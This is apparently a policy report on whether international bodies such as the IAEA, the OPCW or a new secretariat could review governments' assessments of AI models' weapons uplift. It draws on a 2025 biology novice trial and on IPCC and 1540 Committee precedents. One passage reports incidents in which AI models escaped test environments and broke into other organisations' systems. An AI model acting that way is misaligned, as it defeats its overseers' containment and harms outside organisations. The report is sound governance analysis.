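| Part of the file | Existing body | What it checks now | What a review of Country A would still need |
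|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | OPCW | Declarations, plants and samples | AI specialists and a decision to accept AI assessments |
| Biological | The BWC's Implementation Support Unit | Nothing | Almost everything, though members are negotiating a scientific mechanism |
| Nuclear and radiological | IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities | A mandate for AI models, and reviewers who may see weapons designs |
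| Cyber | No comparable body | Nothing | A reviewing body of any kind |

The IAEA has the most experienced inspectors of any of these bodies, but they mainly check nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the agency verify that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. These inspections help because a novice with excellent advice would still need the material, which M cannot supply, but they do not assess how good M's advice is.

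The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The treaty also forbids them to help other states make nuclear weapons, so they could not give an ordinary international team a file containing design information. Reviewers of the nuclear part of an assessment would probably have to come from states that already have nuclear weapons.

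The IAEA has one service that resembles expert review. At a government's invitation, it sends foreign specialists to examine how well the country protects its nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The government usually decides whether to publish their report. The IAEA could offer something similar for AI assessments, but it would need its members' approval, and the service would cover only the nuclear part of each assessment.

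There is no inspectorate for cyberattacks that could be extended. The UN's 2024 convention against cybercrime covers criminal law and the exchange of evidence, and the UN's forum on cybersecurity is where governments discuss how states should behave. Neither tests hacking tools or reviews a government's estimate of what those tools can do. Many countries could not easily fill the gap themselves. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

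### What the calls of 2026 ask for

Heads of government called for a new international body in autumn 2026, and experts had made similar proposals earlier. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and others called for an AI treaty with a compliance commission modelled on the IAEA, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). In 2024, a group of scientists suggested that countries set up national AI authorities first and an international body later, as Fortune (2024) reported.

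On 21 September, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway initiated. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

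The call does not mention national assessments, but the plan for meetings depends on them. Somebody has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and the government that tested it would often be the first to know. If Country A reports that M gives little help, nobody calls a meeting. The institution would therefore need the power to question that conclusion. Otherwise, Country A alone could decide whether other states discussed M. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a similar gap in the new US–China channel for AI incidents, because it is unclear which incidents would justify using it.

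Press accounts disagree about whether France signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. The official list of 21 September names leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but no leader from France, Britain, Japan, the United States or China. The call stayed open, so France may have joined later. Head Topics cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November.

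Two days after the call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The BWC already bans these weapons, so a new ban would add little unless it required governments to find out what their models can do. Amodei is not known to have proposed any review of those findings.

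The scientists' letter of 13 October concerns a different danger. Its signatories, 463 experts from 34 countries according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, were responding to incidents in which models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. They want an international body to set standards for containing models and to keep, and eventually publish, a register of failures. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. Although such a body would learn a great deal about how companies lose control of a model, it would learn little about whether M can help a novice grow a virus.

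The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) comes closest to the subject. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Country A's neighbours could then compare its results with other countries' and might notice that its groups were unusually small. But the declaration appoints nobody to make the comparison, and Country A could withhold its task list by calling it sensitive.

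France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are on the official list of signatories to the Paris Declaration. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Later counts are higher and differ from each other. Gill spoke of 17 states and 10 developers, while a few days later President Macron claimed 18 leaders of countries and 11 of AI companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Both counts may include later signatures.

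The last of the five texts came from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight". His list of elements includes common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He also spoke of "comparable assessments and common terminology" (WAM, 2026). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The hosts' final statement does not firmly promise any money, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

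| Text | New institution | Nearest it comes to reviewing national assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call | One to set standards, enable verification and convene states | "Verification", without saying of what |
| Amodei's speech | None known | A ban that states would need some way to check |
| Scientists' letter | One for containment standards and a register of failures | Nothing on weapons assessments |
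| Paris Declaration | None, though it gives the Network a role | Findings in a standard format |
| Bridgetown call | Undecided; the framework would have independent oversight | "Comparable assessments" |

None of the leaders' five proposals is known to include a review of national assessments. They mostly concern testing companies' models, which an international body could do itself. But it would then need a laboratory as good as Britain's, and would repeat much of what national institutes have already done. Checking the institutes' files would take fewer people and would still catch a careless trial. Supporters of a new institution could therefore present expert review as the cheapest way to provide the verification and oversight that the leaders have requested.

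### Academic designs for an agency

The most relevant academic proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, describes an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules for AI developers, and its enforcement of them, met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips from them.

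The design is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee air safety without inspecting every aircraft. An AI organisation that worked this way might never need Country A's most dangerous documents. But a competent regulator can still be wrong about a particular model, so the certificate would be weak evidence about M. The organisation would also have to examine a sample of the assessments themselves.

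Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues compared four kinds of institution in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set standards and help states apply them. The paper leaves open whether it would also monitor compliance, the question that matters most for Country A.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Inspectors would verify the halt partly by tracking AI chips. They might discover how much computing power Country A had used to train M, but they would not need to know whether 20 novices per group was enough. A state could therefore comply fully with the agreement and still publish a poor weapons assessment.

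### Three legal forms and their timetables

A treaty organisation could have a right to see Country A's file, because Country A would have accepted a duty to share it when joining. It could also have its own budget, legal protection for its staff and binding rules on secrets. But every government would have to negotiate the text, and most would need their parliament's approval.

The General Assembly could create a UN office by a vote, and every country would have a say in its mandate, but the office, like the UN Panel, could not demand files. States that kept military AI out of the UN Panel's mandate would probably try to keep it out of the office's mandate too. If they succeeded, the mandate would exclude part of the cyber and nuclear work.

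The third form is a small secretariat that a founding group of states sets up by political agreement. It could begin with whatever those states gave it, under rules they wrote. Outsiders might see it as a club. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and rules written by a founding group of rich countries would be another example.

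How quickly each could start work is easier to judge from earlier bodies:

| Body | Starting point | Formal start | First checks on states | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (treaty) | President Eisenhower's speech to the UN, December 1953 | July 1957 | Early 1960s | About eight years |
| OPCW (treaty) | Working group on a chemical weapons ban, 1980 | April 1997 | June 1997 | About 17 years |
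| Financial Action Task Force (no treaty) | G7 summit, July 1989 | The same summit | 1991–92 | Two to three years |

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is the closest precedent for a small secretariat. The G7 governments and a few others founded it without a treaty, and its staff work in Paris at the offices of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It published 40 recommendations in 1990 and then began sending experts from some members to examine how well others applied them. These experts write most of each report, which names the government it criticises.

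Counting from September 2026, a new institution would produce its first review in late 2028 or 2029 at the task force's pace, in about 2034 at the IAEA's, and in about 2043 at the OPCW's. A UN office would probably take longer than the task force but less time than the treaty bodies. UN members agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024 and read its first report 22 months later, but that report was only a synthesis.

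Three cases are too few to support a forecast, and each had unusual advantages or difficulties. The Cold War delayed the chemical weapons treaty, whose members also had to agree on inspections of private industry and the destruction of existing stockpiles. The United States helped found the task force, which worked largely from published laws. An AI secretariat would have to write rules for handling secret files before it could do much, so the earlier date may be optimistic.

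### Delay, duplication, cost and absent powers

The delay would be a serious problem for a treaty organisation, because developers replace their models quickly. Bengio and his co-signatories asked for a compliance commission three years ago, and Guterres is still asking states to begin discussions. Supporters can reply that an institution that is slow to set up would still be useful in the 2030s, when models will probably be more dangerous, and that states can do some of the work before it exists.

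Critics would also say that a new institution duplicates existing ones. Besides the UN Panel, the Network and the treaty bodies, representatives of 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China backed its creation, and it covers governance rules and technical standards, among other subjects, according to Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase*. A Western founding group could easily produce a second organisation with similar aims and a rival membership. But Kazakhstan belongs to the Shanghai organisation and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, so not every government feels obliged to choose between the two groups.

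This objection is strongest if the new institution tries to do everything itself. It could instead send the chemical part of Country A's file to OPCW-designated evaluators, use the UN Panel's common method and borrow testers from national institutes. Its own staff would review the cyber part, which no other body covers, and compare the results across fields. That comparison would show that M had refused most questions in one field and answered freely in another.

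The cost would depend mainly on whether the institution tested models or reviewed documents. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and the OPCW's is below €100 million. Both pay inspectors to visit sites around the world, which an institution that reviewed documents would rarely need to do. Its largest expenses would be secure premises, computers for running models, and salaries that could compete with those at AI companies. If governments lent it most of its reviewers, the secretariat could start with a few dozen staff, though governments would still be paying the people they lent.

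The absence of major powers is a harder objection to answer. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, and China, which accepts a role for the UN, are both missing from the official lists of the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration. An institution that included neither country could not require an assessment of most leading models. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust between the two if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both countries would still have to agree to join, however reluctantly.

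Trager and colleagues would use trade to persuade reluctant states. Macron similarly argued at Bridgetown that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles. The threat of losing that access might work on a small country that wanted to export AI services. It is less credible against the United States, because the founding states' own companies and ministries rely on American models and would suffer from a ban almost immediately.

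The founders could still do useful work without the two powers. They could review one another's assessments, including those of American models and open Chinese ones. They would also have skilled people. Eight of the Network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States, appear on at least one of the two official lists, if the Commission president's signature counts for the European Union.

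### Starting with an interim secretariat

States could set up an interim secretariat now and negotiate its permanent form later. The OPCW began this way. After governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, a preparatory commission in The Hague spent four years hiring staff, training inspectors and writing procedures. This allowed inspectors to start work within weeks of the treaty taking effect in April 1997.

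Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway would be natural founders because they are on both official lists. Britain and France would be too, because of their testing expertise. In the first year they could agree on rules for confidential files, a list of reviewers and a standard form for assessments. They could then try a method review on one volunteered file. Britain would be a good first volunteer, perhaps with its assessment of an OpenAI model's cyber capabilities, because reviewers from Canada and Japan could read the methods without access to the model.

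An adequacy finding on the same file would be harder. OpenAI promised in the Paris Declaration to support independent evaluators "where appropriate", but weeks earlier the US government had asked the company to withhold new models from the British institute. The founders would need permission from both the company and the US government to use the model. They should seek it before announcing the review, since a public refusal would damage the secretariat in its first year.

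An interim body can remain interim for a long time. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force, because several governments that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and governments rely on the data. The treaty would also allow on-site inspections after a suspected test, but nobody can order one until the treaty enters into force. An AI secretariat could end up in a similar position, with good methods and volunteers but no right to see the assessment that worried its members most.

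## The case for leaving review to governments

The governments with the most important assessments may not want any international body to host the review. Washington and Beijing could stay out of a new institution, ignore the UN Panel and withhold their files from the treaty bodies, and they would have reasons to do so even if they had no bad results to hide. A government that shares its file only with partners it chooses keeps control of secrets that could hurt its citizens if leaked. It also answers to those citizens if it gets M wrong, whereas Country A's voters could not remove an international reviewer.

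### What Country A could lose

Suppose Country A's staff find that M can break into the software that runs the country's power stations. Until engineers repair it, the file is a guide to attacking Country A. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and Country A gains little from outside review if its own testers are more skilled than the reviewers.

Reviewers from a rival country might also pass what they learn to their own government. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw safety talks as a source of valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Reading China's files would be more useful than talks. Beijing has good reason to expect American reviewers to read them for intelligence, and Washington would expect the same of Chinese reviewers.

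Access to M also raises a commercial worry, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model. Reviewers who questioned M at length would collect its answers too, though probably far fewer than distillation would require.

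A rival could also use a review to slow Country A down. If Country A had an eight-month lead, like the one the American centre estimated over DeepSeek V4 Pro, making M's developer wait three months for reviewers would use up more than a third of it. A hostile reviewer could cause such a delay just by repeatedly asking for more data. This argument is strong against a review that must finish before M goes on sale, but much weaker against a review of a model that people already use.

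Supporters of direct dealing can also argue that the United States and China hardly need an intermediary, because they have most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a Cold War precedent. Under it, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah, with no international organisation involved. The precedent is imperfect, however, because the knowledge in an AI model cannot be counted the way missiles can.

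### Washington's vote against the UN Panel

The United States made its objections public in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the UN Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Inquirer's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member, and 72 states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

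Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the experts had not been chosen transparently. The administration would instead work with "like-minded nations". The panel she objected to only writes syntheses, so the US government would presumably object more strongly to one that judged an American assessment.

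The administration has since become readier to discuss guardrails, but mainly with China. At a summit in India later that February, it still rejected international efforts to govern AI, according to Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026). Around the start of September, it urged the G20 countries to avoid new rules for AI. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The administration is not known to have withdrawn its objections to the UN Panel.

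The United States does sign agreements with partners it chooses. In November it adopted a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine other countries, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Five of the nine belong to the Network: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration covers theft, smuggling and infrastructure, not the review of assessments, but the same group could agree to that too.

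### Company auditors and partner institutes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to inform regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovene newspaper Delo.

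An outside auditor could still make a national assessment more reliable. Country A may depend on test data from M's developer, and an auditor with access to the developer's logs might notice that the developer had left out its most worrying runs. How much an audit helped would depend largely on who chose and paid the auditor. But even a very good auditor would be checking the company, and Country A could still draw a bad conclusion from honestly reported data.

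Evaluation institutes can check each other's work more directly. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their institutes would align methods, test a model together and explore staff exchanges. That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report. The tests covered biological and cyber capabilities as well as safeguards, so they were closer to weapons risk than any of the Network's known joint exercises. Two institutes that trust each other can evidently share sensitive work without an international body to host it.

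The arrangement has a weakness for the junior partner, since the US government was able to interrupt Britain's early access to new models in September 2026. The two institutes assessed a company's product side by side, but neither published a judgement of the other government's conclusions.

### What the US–China dialogue has covered

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit on 24 September to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The two leaders met there on 19 November and discussed AI, so the exchange took place if that interpretation is right. No separate session of the dialogue is publicly known.

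Cyberattacks were on Washington's agenda from the start. Chen reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring attacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking companies in both countries to "police themselves". It is less clear whether anyone raised biological or chemical weapons. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview in The Straits Times, named bioweapons as a shared concern but did not say they were on the agenda. VOA reported that people briefed on the preparations also expected talks on misuse of AI, which could include weapons.

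The announced results were about other things. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the summit, the incident channel was not yet working.

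Bessent's 10 November remark is more relevant to Country A's file. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would give each side much of the material for a method review, though neither would have to issue a finding. Neither government is known to have announced that the exchange has begun.

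### China's preference for the UN

Beijing's own documents are much more favorable to international bodies. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI, and calls for testing and assessment based on risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 China published an action plan that again gave the UN a central role, and Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which governments agreed to establish a year later. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026).

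Neither document offers a Chinese assessment for foreign review, and China gives up little by supporting a UN institution while nobody is asking that institution to inspect anything. China may also want governments to have more influence over a host than scientists would like. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the UN Panel some guidance and have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any such role for governments during the talks on the panel. China usually negotiates alongside this bloc at the UN.

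China may have no unified national assessment to review. According to Delo's commentary, China has no central body for AI safety and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Many of its most skilled specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese companies are also "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

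Beijing is also willing to deal directly with Washington. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China seems to care a great deal about equal treatment. Chen reported that a blog affiliated with state media argued shortly before the September talks that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models.

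### What everyone else would learn

A review by a rival could in theory reassure other countries more than a review by a friend. If Country A's fiercest competitor examined the trial of M and found nothing wrong, a neighbour would have good reason to believe the result. This only works if the neighbour learns of the result and the two rivals have no shared interest in keeping problems quiet.

Neither condition seems safe to assume. The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit already differ on a trivial point. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If the two governments disagreed about a trial with a virus, Kenya would have two conflicting accounts and no file to check them against. The two governments also share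 an interest in light regulation. China signed the Carolina Principles, the agreement against AI-specific rules from the September G20 meeting. Each could easily overlook a fault in the other's assessment in return for the same favour.

Direct channels are also fragile. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An international organisation has staff and rules that outlast an election, although a government can withdraw.

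The two governments may also know less than the argument assumes. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Delo's commentary, no US federal law requires companies to report incidents or dangerous capabilities, so the US government may not have this information to share with Beijing or a host.

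Still, these objections do not justify choosing a host that neither the United States nor China joins, because it would not see their assessments of most leading models. The world would learn more about those models from a limited review that both governments accepted than from a thorough one they refused to join.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Exchanging access to models is a poor place to start, because the United States would give up more than it gained. American testers can already download the leading open Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. This could change, because Chinese companies have announced products that they compare to Mythos. If they keep such models closed, the United States will want access to them too.

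Methods are easier to exchange. Country A could send a protocol that gave the number of people in each group, the tools they could use, the length of the sessions and whether M's safeguards were on. The protocol would not name a pathogen or include any of M's answers, but reviewers could still judge whether the groups were large enough.

Neither government has published terms for a review, so the following table is a judgement based on what each has said and done.

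| What reviewers ask for | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, without the tasks | Possible with partners, and perhaps with China | Possible if the United States gets the same request |
| Task list and raw data | Perhaps for a few close allies | Unlikely |
| Access to the model | Very unlikely for a rival | Unnecessary for open models, unlikely for closed ones |
| A published finding on its assessment | Unlikely from a UN body | Unlikely, though a UN body would have the best chance |

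The two governments could first exchange protocols privately, then admit a few reviewers from countries that both accept. Those reviewers could confirm to everyone else that the methods were sound without removing any files. For the chemical part, the OPCW would be a natural place to meet, since both countries supported its working group on AI.

The United States would first have to relax its secrecy about how it tests models. China would have to decide which agency could sign a protocol for the whole government.

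## What it costs a scientific body to judge named states

A host that published findings on a named country's assessment would have to criticise that country's government in public. The same government might help to pay the host's staff, choose its experts and vote on its mandate. If the United States and China only exchanged protocols in private, nobody would have to criticise either government publicly.

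### From a summary to a verdict

Anyone may summarise published research, so a synthesis needs almost no legal authority. A compliance finding requires that states have a legal obligation and have given the host body the power to rule on whether they met it. Method reviews and adequacy findings fall in between. A state could agree to one such review or finding without a treaty, but it could then refuse the next.

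Reviewers would also need a standard of evidence. Scientists writing a synthesis can report that studies disagree without resolving the disagreement, but reviewers judging Country A's conclusion must first decide how sure they need to be. States have not agreed on any such standard for uplift trials.

A country named in a report would want a right of reply, which nobody needs when a report names no country. It would expect at least to see the draft, correct factual errors and publish an answer, and it might also ask for the right to approve the text.

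The reviewers would need protection from dismissal, from lawsuits by M's developer and from pressure by their own governments. They may also need technical protection against cyberattacks. Russia attempted one on the OPCW in 2018, the year the organisation gained the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks (IDSA, *CBW Magazine*, 2018).

Judging named states could do the most harm to people who had no part in the judgment. A government that resents a finding can hold up the host organization's budget, elections or next scientific report, damaging work that nobody disputes.

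### One trial that supports opposite verdicts

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows why it is difficult for a host to avoid these problems by reporting numbers without a judgement.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

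Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Reviewers would probably approve this trial's methods. An independent statistician assigned the groups, the staff who marked the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main outcome before the work began. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

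The conclusion is harder to approve because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate to about 17%.

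The team then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. But other results point the same way. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. Even so, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

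If Country A had run this trial and concluded that M gives "little uplift", the verdict would depend on how reviewers interpreted that phrase. The thresholds below are invented, but a reasonable person could defend any of them.

| Meaning of "little uplift" | Result of the trial | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference in completing the core sequence | P = 0.759 | Yes |
| Best estimate below 1.5 times per task | 1.42 | Yes |
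| Best estimate below 1.25 times per task | 1.42 | No |
| Upper end of the interval below 3 | 2.62 | Yes |
| Upper end of the interval below 2 | 2.62 | No |
| A benefit is less likely than not | 85.5% probability of a benefit | No |

Assuming log-normal uncertainty, a rough calculation from the published interval gives about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on a typical task. Whether 13% is acceptable depends on how many people might try, how much harm one success would do and how much would be lost by restricting M needlessly. Biologists can inform those estimates, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a society should bear. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and users' skill with them keep changing.

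Anyone who writes "little" in a synthesis has therefore already picked a row of the table. Few people will object when the sentence is about research in general, but once it is about Country A, that country's diplomats will ask who chose the threshold and why. A host could print every figure and leave out the adjective, which would satisfy statisticians. But a minister deciding whether to allow M would then supply the adjective, and could pick whichever row suited the government.

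### How governments edit climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has produced syntheses for governments since 1990. Scientists write its reports, but its members are countries. Under its rules, approval means that governments agree on a text line by line, while acceptance means that they endorse it as balanced without debating each line (IPCC, 2018). Governments approve the short summaries for policymakers and accept the long chapters behind them. After that, authors may change a chapter's substance only to keep it consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024).

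*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how an approval session works. The chair projects the draft on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the scientists who wrote it say whether each change fits the underlying chapter. This gives the scientists a good chance of stopping a false sentence, but they find it much harder to keep a true sentence that delegates want removed.

In 2014, governments argued over figures that grouped countries by income and greenhouse gas emissions. After three days without agreement, they deleted four figures and the related paragraphs from the summary. The opponents feared that negotiators would use the groups in talks on a new climate agreement. If governments fought this hard over categories that accused no country of breaking a promise, they would probably fight harder over a sentence saying that Country A had misjudged a weapons risk.

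Line-by-line approval helps because governments find it awkward to reject a text they have agreed to, though they can still try. Hughes notes that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming at that year's climate conference. Publicity can also restrain an objector. At a 1995 session, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

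The UN Panel's rules under resolution 79/325 do not require this kind of approval for its findings. Governments might demand it as a condition of letting the panel judge them. The panel should refuse, because such approval would let Country A edit its own review.

The IPCC also suffers from political disputes, even though it does not judge states. In 2025 its members again failed to agree on when its next reports should appear (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to examine drafts. A body that reviewed national AI assessments would have similar arguments about timetables, as well as any caused by its verdicts.

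### The committee that records measures and avoids verdicts

The Security Council's 1540 Committee works on a problem close to AI misuse. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Because the obligation is binding, the committee has a legal basis for judging whether states comply, which no host for AI reviews has yet.

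The 1540 Committee's experts fill in a table for each country, called a matrix, which lists its laws and enforcement measures. According to the committee's *1540 Matrices*, these tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance". An X in a box means that the experts found evidence of a relevant measure, not that the state has fully met its obligation. A question mark means that the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means that the experts had too little information to enter either.

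The state also has great control over the result. It comments on the draft and agrees on the contents, and the committee publishes the matrix only if the state consents.

In return for this restraint, the committee gets wide cooperation. About 185 states have sent it at least one report, and some ask it for help with their laws. The Council has extended the committee's mandate until November 2032, according to a 1540 Committee statement by its chair. This success is limited because states can easily file reports that nobody will criticise.

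A matrix for AI assessments could have boxes for whether a government had tested models for biological uplift, whether novices had done laboratory work and whether testers had switched off the safeguards. Country A would get an X for running its trial, even though 20 people per group was too few to support its conclusion. Its neighbours would learn that the trial existed, which is useful if they suspected Country A had done nothing, but they would not learn whether to believe the result.

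### The vote that let the OPCW name attackers

The OPCW's members chose the opposite course in 2018, when they gave the organization a mandate to assign blame for chemical attacks. The Security Council had created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. That team's mandate lapsed in 2017, and Russian vetoes blocked attempts to restart independent investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Until the 2018 decision, OPCW staff could establish that someone had used sarin or chlorine, but not say who.

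Britain proposed that the OPCW itself identify the culprits. Russia objected that this "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", as AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reported. Supporters relied on Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the conference of member states review compliance and take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope.

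The OPCW's members adopted *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria and report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. For attacks outside Syria, the Director-General may help identify the attackers only if the country where the attack happened is investigating it and asks for help. The members did not give the accused state a right to approve the findings.

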